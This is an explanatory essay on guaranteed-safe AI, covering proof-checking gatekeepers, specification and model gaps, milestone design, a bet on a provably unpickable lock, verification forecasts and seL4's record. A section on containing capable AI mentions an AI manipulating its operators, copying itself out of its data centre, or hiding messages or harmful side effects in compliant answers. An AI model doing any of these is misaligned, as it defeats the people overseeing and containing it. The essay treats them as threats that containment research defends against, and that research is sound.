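# Intermediate milestones and feedback loops in provable-safety research

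## What is provable-safety research, and what would count as an early result?

Provable-safety research is the attempt to keep powerful AI systems safe through mathematical proof. Its central proposal, guaranteed-safe AI, is a family of designs in which an AI's output takes effect only if a computer can check a proof that the output meets a stated safety requirement. The field builds on formal verification, in which engineers prove that a system, as they have modelled it, meets a requirement in every case the model covers. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) dates the routine use of automatic provers on chip designs and critical software to about 2000. Researchers now hope to apply these methods to AI that may be smarter than the people in charge of it.

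AI developers have mostly relied on tests. They try many inputs, or hire people to try them, and fix what goes wrong. Tests can find faults, but passing them doesn't show how the system will behave on inputs nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The position paper, written by seventeen researchers, grouped several earlier proposals under one name and described the parts they share.

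### One proposal accepted, one refused

In a hypothetical example, an AI that nobody trusts controls a heated tank in a chemical plant. The tank is at 40°C, and the AI proposes running the heater for ten minutes.

The plant's engineers have written a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In this model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by 0.2 to 0.6 degrees, so ten minutes will leave the tank between 42 and 46 degrees. The engineers have also written a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here, it requires that the tank never exceed 50 degrees. A verifier checks whether the specification holds in the world model. It does, so the verifier issues a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small trusted program can check. The gatekeeper, the component that lets an output take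 effect only if its proof checks, confirms the certificate and switches the heater on.

Now the AI proposes twenty minutes instead. The predicted range runs from 44 to 52, no proof exists, and the heater stays off. At no point did anyone need to know why the AI wanted the heat or how it arrived at the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whatever methods produced the AI, and even if its inner workings remain unreadable. (An idle heater is harmless. Where doing nothing is dangerous, as in a moving car, the design also needs a backup controller, a simple trusted one that takes over.)

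The position paper's formal definition has the same structure. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions and O the observations. A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set because some uncertainty can't be given probabilities. The tank model, for example, gives a range of heating rates but no probabilities within it. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the guarantee holds if the value falls within a permitted range. Under this definition the verifier checks the whole policy, whereas the tank's gatekeeper checks each output as it arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues count both as guaranteed-safe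 AI.

People use the word "gatekeeper" in different ways. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, uses it for a whole workflow, including AI models that help to write the world model and search for proofs. Omohundro uses it more narrowly in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an essay by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper. His gatekeeper stands between a complicated AI and the world and only checks the proof, which takes little computation. The narrow sense is more useful because it refers only to the part that people have to trust.

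### Why the prover need not be trusted

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and finding one can be extremely hard because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking a proof is easy, since a program only has to confirm that each step follows by an allowed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python program that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The program's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

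Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq. A proof assistant helps with the search for a proof, but a small core, the kernel, checks whether the finished proof is valid. Even if everything outside the kernel is faulty or malicious, a false theorem will not pass. This separation makes the idea plausible for AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both the program and the proof of its correctness, but not the checker.

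Dalrymple takes the idea of a proof certificate from algorithms that deliver, along with an answer, enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. A certificate need not look like a textbook proof. For the tank, it could be one line of arithmetic: 40 + 10 × 0.6 = 46, which is less than 50. For a neural network that controls part of a power grid, it could be a large mathematical object that took weeks of computing to find. In both cases, checking the certificate takes far less work than finding it.

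### What a proof leaves open

For a proof to ensure that an AI's action is safe, three things must be true. The program, or the single action, must meet the specification, the specification must express what people want, and the model of the world must be accurate. The proof establishes only the first.

The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people want. Suppose the batch in the tank spoils after an hour above 44 degrees, but the specification omits this. The gatekeeper will let the AI hold the tank at 46 degrees all day, with a valid certificate every time. Engineers can close this gap by adding a line to the specification, but a word like "harm" is harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows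 it, and people disagree about the borderline cases. Engineers could instead specify something measurable that usually goes along with harm, but by Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. A more capable AI may therefore need a more accurate specification.

Defenders of the approach respond by proposing narrower specifications. Ammann would have them define the states a system must not enter in a given setting, without trying to capture human preferences as a whole. Omohundro proposes something similar for DNA synthesis machines. A machine would produce only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved, so it would not have to judge which sequences are safe. The proof would need to show that no one could make it produce any others.

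The model gap is the difference between the world model and the world. If the tank's stirrer fails and the liquid near the heater warms by 1.1 degrees a minute, it will reach 51 degrees after ten minutes, and the tank will overheat even though the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, makes the same point about the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the correct running of the onboard software but not the physical landing. Dickson adds that people must still establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

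Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the effect of the model gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the system meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. This is one reason the position paper suggests deploying a system for limited periods and verifying it again each time. Shorter periods help only if engineers use the pauses to compare predictions with measurements and correct the model. Otherwise, the bound for ten consecutive periods of 100 steps is still about 37%. Someone also has to estimate ε from experience with the real system, because no proof supplies it.

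AI that is better at finding proofs does not narrow either gap. Ammann (2026), by then director of the British programme, accepts this in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, what people have to trust is increasingly the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and that human auditors should focus on these.

### Models that leave room for error

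Ammann argues that a model doesn't have to match the world exactly, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. This is Ammann's main reply to critics, who often object that a model is never the world. A model that meets this condition is called a sound overapproximation, and it may also allow things that can't happen. The tank model, for example, contains a range of heating rates, and the proof holds for every rate in that range. The claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the temperature, and making it doesn't require a complete measurement of the starting conditions.

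Ammann applies this to viruses. Predicting the course of an illness would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

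Soundness leads to wrongful refusals of this kind. If the tank's true heating rate was 0.3 degrees a minute, the twenty-minute plan would have ended at a harmless 46 degrees, and the gatekeeper blocked it only because the model could not rule out 52. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that a sound gatekeeper for arbitrary computer programs cannot avoid some wrongful refusals. The paper defines a guardrail as a machine that decides whether a given program may run on a given input. A guardrail is sound if it blocks everything dangerous and complete if it blocks only what is dangerous. For any non-trivial class of dangerous programs, no algorithm can be both, because it would then solve an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm can solve. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

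The title of that paper overstates what this theorem proves. A guardrail can be sound even if it also blocks some harmless programs, and guaranteed-safe AI requires only soundness. The theorem also does not apply to every bounded domain, meaning a setting with few enough states, actions and outside influences for engineers to model it explicitly. For example, a gatekeeper that approves or rejects a handful of heater settings can in principle get all of them right.

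The two sides disagree sharply about how much harmless activity a sound gatekeeper would refuse in practice. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the position paper but did not sign it, replied to Ammann that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The tank example illustrates the worry. If engineers could establish only that the heating rate lies between 0 and 5 degrees a minute, the gatekeeper would have to refuse any plan longer than two minutes. In a hospital or a city, the range they could establish might be so wide that the gatekeeper would approve almost nothing. Hatfield-Dodds added that a demonstration project would be welcome and that papers full of detail would not persuade. No theorem rules out useful overapproximations in general or guarantees them, so the demand for a working example seems right on this point.

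### How strong a guarantee

"Guaranteed" covers a range of strengths. The position paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10, and the tank can illustrate each step.

| Level | What the verifier supplies | In the case of the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The operators rely on their impression of the AI |
| 1–3 | Tests, at first improvised, then standardised, then partly randomised | Engineers try out a few hundred heating plans |
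| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, from outside the system or with a view of its internal states | A program hunts for plans that overheat the tank |
| 6–7 | An estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing | A figure for the chance of overheating, with unknown error |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time | The figure and its margin of error |
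| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero | "At most a 1% chance of exceeding 50 degrees" |
| 10 | A level 9 proof short enough for people to read and check | One line of arithmetic |

Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can "prove" an AI safe comes from reading the word as a claim of certainty, which is only one case of level 9. Ammann gives a weaker and more realistic example, a proof that a certain subsystem has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 15°C during its operation. Engineers can rely on that bound within the model's assumptions. An estimate at level 6 or 7 is not reliable in the same way because, although it improves with more computation, at any given moment it may have missed an important way the system could fail.

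The position paper has similar scales for the other two components. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model that someone has proved to be a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete statement of everything people might want in every context, at level 7. Hand-written specifications of limited properties are at level 3, and engineers routinely write them when designing automatic controllers.

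The three scales are independent, and a high grade on one cannot make up for a low grade on another. A level 9 proof about a black-box simulator is rigorous, but the simulator's accuracy is unknown. A team's claim to have "proved" a controller safe is therefore hard to assess without the grades for its model and specification.

### The AI it is meant for

Ammann aims the approach at a range of AI capability. The range runs from systems that could greatly increase a malicious person's power to do large-scale harm up to systems that could discover and exploit unknown physical principles by computation alone, since no model that people now write could predict what those would do. AI within this range may be too dangerous to use directly, because it might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself out of its data centre, or carry out AI research unaided. Guaranteed-safe AI would contain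 such a system and still get useful work out of it, without trying to change its goals. Tegmark and Omohundro set no upper limit because, they argue, even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. This is true in mathematics, but in the physical world it is true only as far as the model is accurate, so Ammann's narrower claim is easier to defend.

The proof concerns what would happen in the world model if an output took effect, not the billions of numerical weights inside a large AI model. Hatfield-Dodds has called those weights intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees. The proof can still involve small neural networks, since a world model may contain some, and Dalrymple's programme planned to turn large models into controllers simple enough to verify.

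A contained AI might still hide a message or a harmful side effect inside an answer that meets the specification. To prevent this, Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence over the world. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, one could limit how much choice the AI has among acceptable answers. A reader of the essay asked what share of economically valuable work would fit such restrictions, but no one in the discussion gave a figure.

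Ammann says the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. The complaint has merit, but it leaves open whether success in the closed domains would be evidence about anything wider.

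### What an early result could be worth

The general case is assuring the safety of highly capable AI that acts across open-ended human settings. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can test parts of the design in bounded domains, and some terms help in judging the results.

A milestone is a result, stated in advance, that an outsider could judge as reached or missed. "A controller with a proven safety bound that outperforms the present one on a simulated grid by next December" qualifies, but "better world models" is too vague to judge. A feedback loop is a repeated test whose outcome shows researchers what to change. For example, the plant's engineers have a feedback loop if they compare the measured heating rate with the predicted range every day and revise the range when a reading falls outside it. A project can have a milestone without a feedback loop, since a one-off demonstration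 can fail in public without anyone learning why.

The signal of a result is how much it should change the estimated chance that the approach works in the general case. By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the approach works equal the old odds times the probability of seeing the result if the approach works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the approach does not. Suppose the estimate starts at 10%, and researchers would reach a milestone with 90% probability if the approach works in general and 80% if it does not. Reaching the milestone raises the estimate to about 11%, and missing it lowers the estimate to about 5%. A milestone that nearly everyone expects researchers to reach is informative mainly when they miss it.

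An early result can be useful in itself, correct the research, or provide evidence about the general case. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "quick partial successes" such as tamper-resistant sensors and remote kill switches, which would be worth having even if the larger programme failed. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is easy to write a formal specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and that computers meeting it would be a public good. A result can correct the research by exposing a missing assumption or a tool that its users cannot work with. After public comment on the first version of his plan, Dalrymple moved the funding call for practical applications from last place to second, so that users' needs would shape the tools while they were still being designed.

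A result often has much more of one of these values than the other. For example, a verified login program could prevent many break-ins but barely affect anyone's view of whether people can contain advanced AI, while a failed attempt to model a hospital might teach researchers a lot without helping the hospital. Ammann's revised plan makes a related distinction between the direct benefits of verified systems, the benefits of tools that others can build on, and "discursive" impact, a change in what experts and regulators believe is achievable. Discursive impact is easy to mistake for signal, because a striking demonstration can change opinion more than its evidence warrants.

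Intermediate tests also help funders of ambitious research avoid spending for a decade without knowing whether the work is succeeding. Dalrymple's plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk projects, envisaged a payoff within fifteen years. Each part of the programme would challenge a specific sceptical claim, such as the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Several awards would start small and grow only if the first stage went well, and theorists could change direction every quarter or even every month. For applications, the plan favoured problems that come in graded sizes, from trivial to beyond current practice, and already have a working solution. Researchers could then see at what size their methods stopped working and whether they outperformed the existing solution.

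## Which early results have been proposed, forecast or bet on?

Tegmark and Omohundro ended their 2023 paper with a list of challenge problems and invited readers to work on them. Some of the paper's goals are much easier to test than others. Hackers can test a computer designed to keep out anyone without valid credentials by trying to break in. A "provable contract" is harder to test. Omohundro describes it as hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it senses any form of physical tampering. Testers can drill, freeze or X-ray it, but they can't try methods that nobody has thought of yet. For those methods, the claim depends on the physics model behind the proof.

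A year later, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, listed fourteen projects in *Provably Safe AI* (2024). The table groups them by what could show that a project had succeeded.

| What could show success | Projects |
|---|---|
| An attack on a finished system | A provably unpickable mechanical lock; provable hardware such as tamper-evident sensors; small demonstration networks, such as a secure camera system; a demonstration of provable safety in some domain |
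| A check by computer | Translation between formal languages; a library of machine-learning methods with proven bounds; formal models of security and cryptography |
| Comparison with measurements | Digital twins (simulations of real systems); formal specifications for physical systems; a formal model of mechanical engineering |
| Years of use by other people | Better methods for writing specifications; a library of reusable specifications; a development process for guaranteed-safe AI; industry coordination and governance |

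None of the fourteen items had a deadline or a judge, so none was yet a milestone. The safety demonstration, for instance, requires showing that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe condition. Someone must choose the system, the capabilities and the condition before anyone can attempt an attack. The lock is the most concrete item because everyone knows roughly what picking a lock means.

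A translated theorem may pass the new language's checker and still mean something different from the original. Formal models of security have a similar weakness. Wei Dai, a commenter with a background in cryptography, recalled that cryptographers took decades to define seemingly much simpler concepts, and asked whether any expert in formal methods thought the proposed definitions were achievable soon. Omohundro had argued that defences against AI-driven attacks need formal rules, and that researchers should already be working out which classes of attack those rules must cover.

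Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against the machine-learning library, at least if its bounds had to be non-trivial. Graphics chips don't always give the same result for the same calculation, and number formats vary. Omohundro replied that a sound overapproximation would be enough here too, using an interval certain to contain the result. Another commenter objected that for a large language model the intervals would become too wide to rule anything out.

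Omohundro gives a small example of how that happens, computing x − x for x between 0 and 1. The simplest interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated, so its extremes are 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and it returns the interval from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of x into ten pieces and handling each separately narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But a function with d inputs then needs 10ᵈ cases, which is impractical for thousands of inputs. Better methods track how quantities are related, and Omohundro expects AI provers to find good ones. He also granted that bounding large networks might be the wrong approach, and would rather have the AI write a small program with a proof of its safety. The commenter thought that requiring this for every dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

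Tegmark's later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes a more ordinary target. His team is trying to produce a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal, which would be the first verified app of its kind. Many people could use it, and a computer could check the proof. The team still needs to state publicly which properties the proof must cover, since "verified" could refer to the encryption alone or to everything the app does on a phone.

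### Waiting for better tools

Goldhaber and Omohundro advise readers to prepare for powerful future AI tools instead of putting much effort into building systems with 2024 tools. They imagine a team that spends a year designing, building and testing software that lets an AI safely control an industrial process. They suggest that two years later, an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon from a specification of the requirements.

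For software, the advice has proved fairly sound. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A team that had spent 2024 and 2025 proving such properties by hand could now do much of that work faster. But the most hopeful scenario in the 2024 document was too early. In it, groups adapt an open AI model in 2025 to write verified replacements for existing programs, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. In October 2026 Anthropic still described most software as "riddled with bugs".

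Waiting for better proof tools does more harm when the specification is the uncertain part. Suppose two teams want to control the heated tank from the earlier example. One starts in mid-2024 with ordinary tools and has a controller running by mid-2025. A batch soon spoils, and the engineers learn that they should have limited the time above 44 degrees. The other team waits until mid-2026 and gets its controller in an afternoon, with a valid proof and the same omission. It discovers the problem a year after the first team, because even with better proof tools the omission only shows once the tank is running. The second team could write specifications while it waits, as several of the fourteen projects would have it do, but it would have little to correct them against.

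A commenter on the list thought replacing society's infrastructure with provably safe versions would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI help. Omohundro answered that AIs would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but expected the delays to come from changing people's habits and upgrading large physical systems.

The advice to wait also conflicts with one of the authors' reasons for urgency. They expect the public to demand secure infrastructure after an AI-powered attack on, say, the power grid, and they want small demonstration networks ready for adoption when that happens. They cited a prediction market that gave a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. For the networks to be ready in time, someone would have had to build them with the tools then available.

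### The bet on an unpickable lock

The goal of the lock project is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Designers would simulate locks and the ways of picking them, verify human designs, and have AI generate new ones. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or by "just-being-pickable". He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to $10,000 on his prediction, at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, explaining that his claim was that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

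Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a lock design formally verified to be impossible to pick mechanically, and at least three consistent physical copies exist. If both conditions are met, the bet continues to the end of 2027. Goldhaber then wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON. If an attempt succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.

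Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, arguing that even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock that can be made only once is of no practical use, and that someone might bend a part a few hours into a challenge and leave the contest unfinished. Goldhaber agreed. The design must also allow at least a thousand distinct keys with verified security, although nobody has to make a thousand locks. The people trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design beforehand, so that its security does not depend on secrecy.

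The arbiter is Raemon, a member of the Lightcone team, which runs the forum LessWrong. Raemon admitted to knowing little about the field and expected to defer to a majority vote of the team. If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, each side gives half its stake to a charity they both accept. That would cost Hatfield-Dodds $5,000 and Goldhaber $500, so Hatfield-Dodds has good reason to find skilled lockpickers.

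The bettors largely left the arbiter to decide what counts as picking. One commenter asked about custom devices that open a lock by some surprising but non-destructive mechanical means, and suggested ruling out a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another thought that defining "pick" well was a large part of the challenge, so the bettors shouldn't settle it in advance. This is a small example of the specification gap, since a proof might cover thin metal tools but not an electronic key that changes shape as it senses pressure.

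Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. He noted that a burglar can open many front doors by inserting a "bump key", a key with its cuts filed down, and tapping it with a mallet. He would physically separate the part of the lock that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks it. Current locks do both at once, so a lockpicker can learn about the correct key by feel. This design principle is plausible, but a proof would still have to show that no vibration or sound carries information from one part to the other.

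Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical hardware to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might achieve. Leaving aside the charity outcome, someone who risks $1,000 to win $10,000 breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning, so Goldhaber's revised estimate was close to break-even. As of 21 July 2026, no one in the discussion had reported a settlement or a verified lock. The first deadline is 31 December 2026, so the bet was still open in early December.

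### The charge of "vaporware"

By early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds had dismissed the wider programme of guaranteed-safe AI as "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. He did so in the same comment on Ammann's essay in which he called useful overapproximations "risible".

One person replied that the accusation was unfair, because less than a year had passed since the position paper and about a year and a half since Tegmark and Omohundro's. The writer knew of no researcher in the field who had promised a significant project for 2024. According to the writer, several researchers thought the work should be conceptual for now, and planned to use coming advances in AI-assisted coding and in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary text into formal mathematics. The writer pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the agency behind Dalrymple's programme, as upcoming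 tests, and conceded that compelling demonstrations did not yet exist, but thought this hardly comparable to *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game released more than a decade late.

The reply is right that nobody had missed a promised delivery. However, its defence shares a weakness with the advice to wait for better tools. If researchers can always postpone building until the tools improve, critics can never point to a date on which the approach failed. Goldhaber's bet and forecasts with deadlines avoid this problem.

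### Forecasts for compilers, Linux and chips

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, forecast several such results, giving each a probability above 80% by the end of 2027. They include proofs of clang and gcc, the compilers that turn most C programs into machine instructions, and a proof that the Linux operating system has no memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Irving also expects a major company to have verified a whole chip internally by then.

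These probabilities apply to each forecast separately. If the three were independent and each had exactly an 80% chance, the probability that all three come true would be about 51% (0.8³). But they are likely to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on AI getting better at writing proofs.

Irving attached a caveat about specifications written by AI. For example, if an AI writes both the statement to be proved about a compiler and the proof, it might prove only that the compiler never crashes, or leave out the optimisations where most mistakes occur, and the proof checker would accept the proof in either case.

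*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* takes this worry further. Decades of emails, bug reports and even tweets record what existing software is supposed to do, and an AI agent sees little of this. The people who operate the software may not know either. This is a strong objection to verifying everything that old software does. It is weaker against Irving's Linux forecast, because an engineer can define a memory error without knowing the purpose of the program. Compilers fall in between, because the C language has a written standard, but much working code relies on behavior of particular compilers that the standard does not require.

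*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) gives the chip forecast some support. Its author, a formal-methods specialist working alone with consumer AI subscriptions, took five weeks to produce a verified stack from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified stacks took expert teams years. The author verified different layers to different standards and does not claim that other people could repeat the result. The demonstration makes the forecast more believable but is far from fulfilling it, because a major company's chip would be much larger than anything one person is likely to design in five weeks.

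Even complete success would leave part of the hardware problem unsolved. Hardware verification goes back to the early 1980s, and Intel funded academic work on it in the 1990s after a division error in its Pentium processor. Omohundro pointed out that chip companies have concentrated on whether their digital circuits are logically correct. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses a memory chip in patterns that flip bits in neighbouring rows, through electrical effects that a logical model omits. A company could therefore report a "verified chip" that is still vulnerable to this attack, unless its model includes the relevant physics.

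### Verifying the infrastructure that AI runs on

Also in June 2026, the American research organisation RAND published an expert study on whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", as Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes it. This differs from asking whether a proof can make an AI's actions safe. A verified data centre might prevent a thief from stealing a model, or keep the model from tampering with its monitors, but the model could still give dangerous advice.

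*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field of AI security, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The agenda accepts that formal verification cannot remove every risk, but argues that securing the parts people can define formally would leave an AI agent fewer weaknesses to exploit. AI that writes code and proofs could also make verification affordable for components that were previously too expensive to verify. Rankings and expert studies can direct money toward such work without showing whether it succeeds.

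RAND has also paid for a direct test. In Galois' *High Voltage*, the verification company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. will try to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. Many private networks depend on this code. It carries out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys before exchanging encrypted messages. Galois will use established tools in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), while Math, Inc. will attempt the same task with newer tools in Lean. The companies hope to cut the work from person-years to days or weeks.

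The project has two acceptable outcomes, which Galois calls "win-win". Either the teams produce a checked proof that the code follows its protocol and is free of memory errors, or they document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short. This makes the project a good feedback loop, because researchers would learn from a failed attempt what to repair. It works less well as a milestone, because neither outcome counts as a failure and the "compressed timeline" has no published end date. A sceptic would learn more if the teams had also said how likely they thought they were to produce the proof.

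Irving's Linux forecast concerns a kernel with tens of millions of lines, and the 1,200-line handshake is less than a ten-thousandth of that size. The comparison is imperfect, because the handshake proof must also show that the code follows its protocol, which is harder than ruling out memory errors. Still, RAND's choice of such a small program as a stress test suggests how much has to change by the end of 2027 for the forecast to come true.

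Researchers on a second project, Keystone, want machine-checked guarantees for inference serving, the software that takes users' queries and runs them through a language model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project, which is funded by ARIA and includes researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Several customers' queries often share one graphics chip, so an error could expose one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut down the service. As of November 2026, the project had only recently begun. The researchers will need to define precisely both the separation of customers' data and the protection against shutdown before anyone can judge a result.

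### Deadlines, judges and attackers

The next table compares the most concrete of these proposals.

| Result | Deadline | Who could judge it | Adversary | Physical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpickable lock | End of 2026 for the design and copies, end of 2027 for the attacks | Raemon or the Lightcone team | Expert lockpickers who have studied the design | Three manufactured locks |
| Proofs of clang and gcc | End of 2027 | Anyone able to check a published proof and its specification | None needed | None |
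| No memory errors in Linux | End of 2027 | The same | None needed, though hackers already search Linux for errors | None, if the proof takes the hardware as given |
| Whole chip inside a company | End of 2027 | The company, unless it publishes the proof | None needed | A physical product, but possibly a purely logical model |
| WireGuard handshake | No published date | Anyone able to check a published proof and its specification | Attackers on the network, as the protocol describes them | None |
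| Keystone | No published date | The same | Hostile customers and outside attackers | Shared graphics chips, if the model includes them |
| Verified Signal | No published date | The same | Depends on the properties proved | None, unless the proof covers the phone |
| Demonstration networks | None | Nobody named | Not yet specified | Cameras or communication equipment |

Irving's forecasts have firm dates and high probabilities, but the results they predict require little or no contact with the physical world. The lock has to be manufactured and then attacked, and even the person betting on it came to think it unlikely. Since the model gap matters most for physical systems, a successful lock would be more informative than one of Irving's proofs. Suppose an observer gives the general approach a 10% chance of working, and expects a successful lock with 20% probability if the approach works and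 5% if it does not. A successful lock would then raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 31%. One of Irving's proofs is closer to the widely expected milestone in the earlier example, which raised the same estimate only to about 11%.

By contrast, missing the widely expected milestone lowered the estimate more than a lost lock bet would, to about 5% rather than about 8.6%. Even the smaller drop may be too large if nobody tries to build the lock. Hatfield-Dodds was willing to discuss making his bets conditional on a registered attempt, but the final terms contain no such condition. He can therefore win because no one funded a lock, which would be stronger evidence about the field's ability to start projects than about whether a provably unpickable lock is possible.

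## Has verified software held up under attack and testing?

Well before AI could write many proofs, experts had verified programs smaller than the compilers and Linux in Irving's forecasts: the core of an operating system, a C compiler and parts of a drone's software. Other people have since used, tested and attacked these programs, and the results are the longest record of how well verified software holds up in practice.

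If proofs work as intended, any flaw in a verified program should lie outside what the proof covers. The specification might omit something, an assumption about the hardware or neighbouring code might be false, or the program that checked the proof might be faulty. Attacks and testing can check this prediction. They can also provide evidence of how much lies outside the proof, how often those parts fail, and whether an attacker can reach them, which can't be established by logic alone.

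### An operating-system kernel with a proof

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system cut down to the code that must have unrestricted control of the hardware. An error in this code can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always does what its specification requires.

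The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel must achieve. An executable specification, translated automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code that runs. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, the team proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or loops forever, and no malformed request can subvert it.

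In 2009 those assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the hardware and the management of the processor's caches. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 lines of verified C. The other 1,200 lines of C, which boot the kernel, and 600 lines of assembly had no proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later added two proofs, described in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One shows that the machine code matches the C, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The other shows that the kernel enforces its rules about access.

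According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume that the hardware, the boot code, and about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors work correctly. They must also assume this of devices that write directly to memory, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets covers only leaks included in the hardware model. The developers know that real hardware has others, such as differences in timing.

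Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for every verified line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. Adding single-use permissions for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the change broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

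Work on the proof also improved the code. Student projects and a port to a second type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The feedback loop was very direct, because when the team couldn't prove a step, the programmers knew where to look.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel and in unverified versions of it, such as the one for multicore processors.

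This claim comes from the project itself and covers only functional correctness defects, which are places where the code departs from its specification. Code that faithfully implements a flawed specification would not count as defective. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and much easier to reason about. Even on this narrow definition, going from 160 known defects to none in the years since is a strong result.

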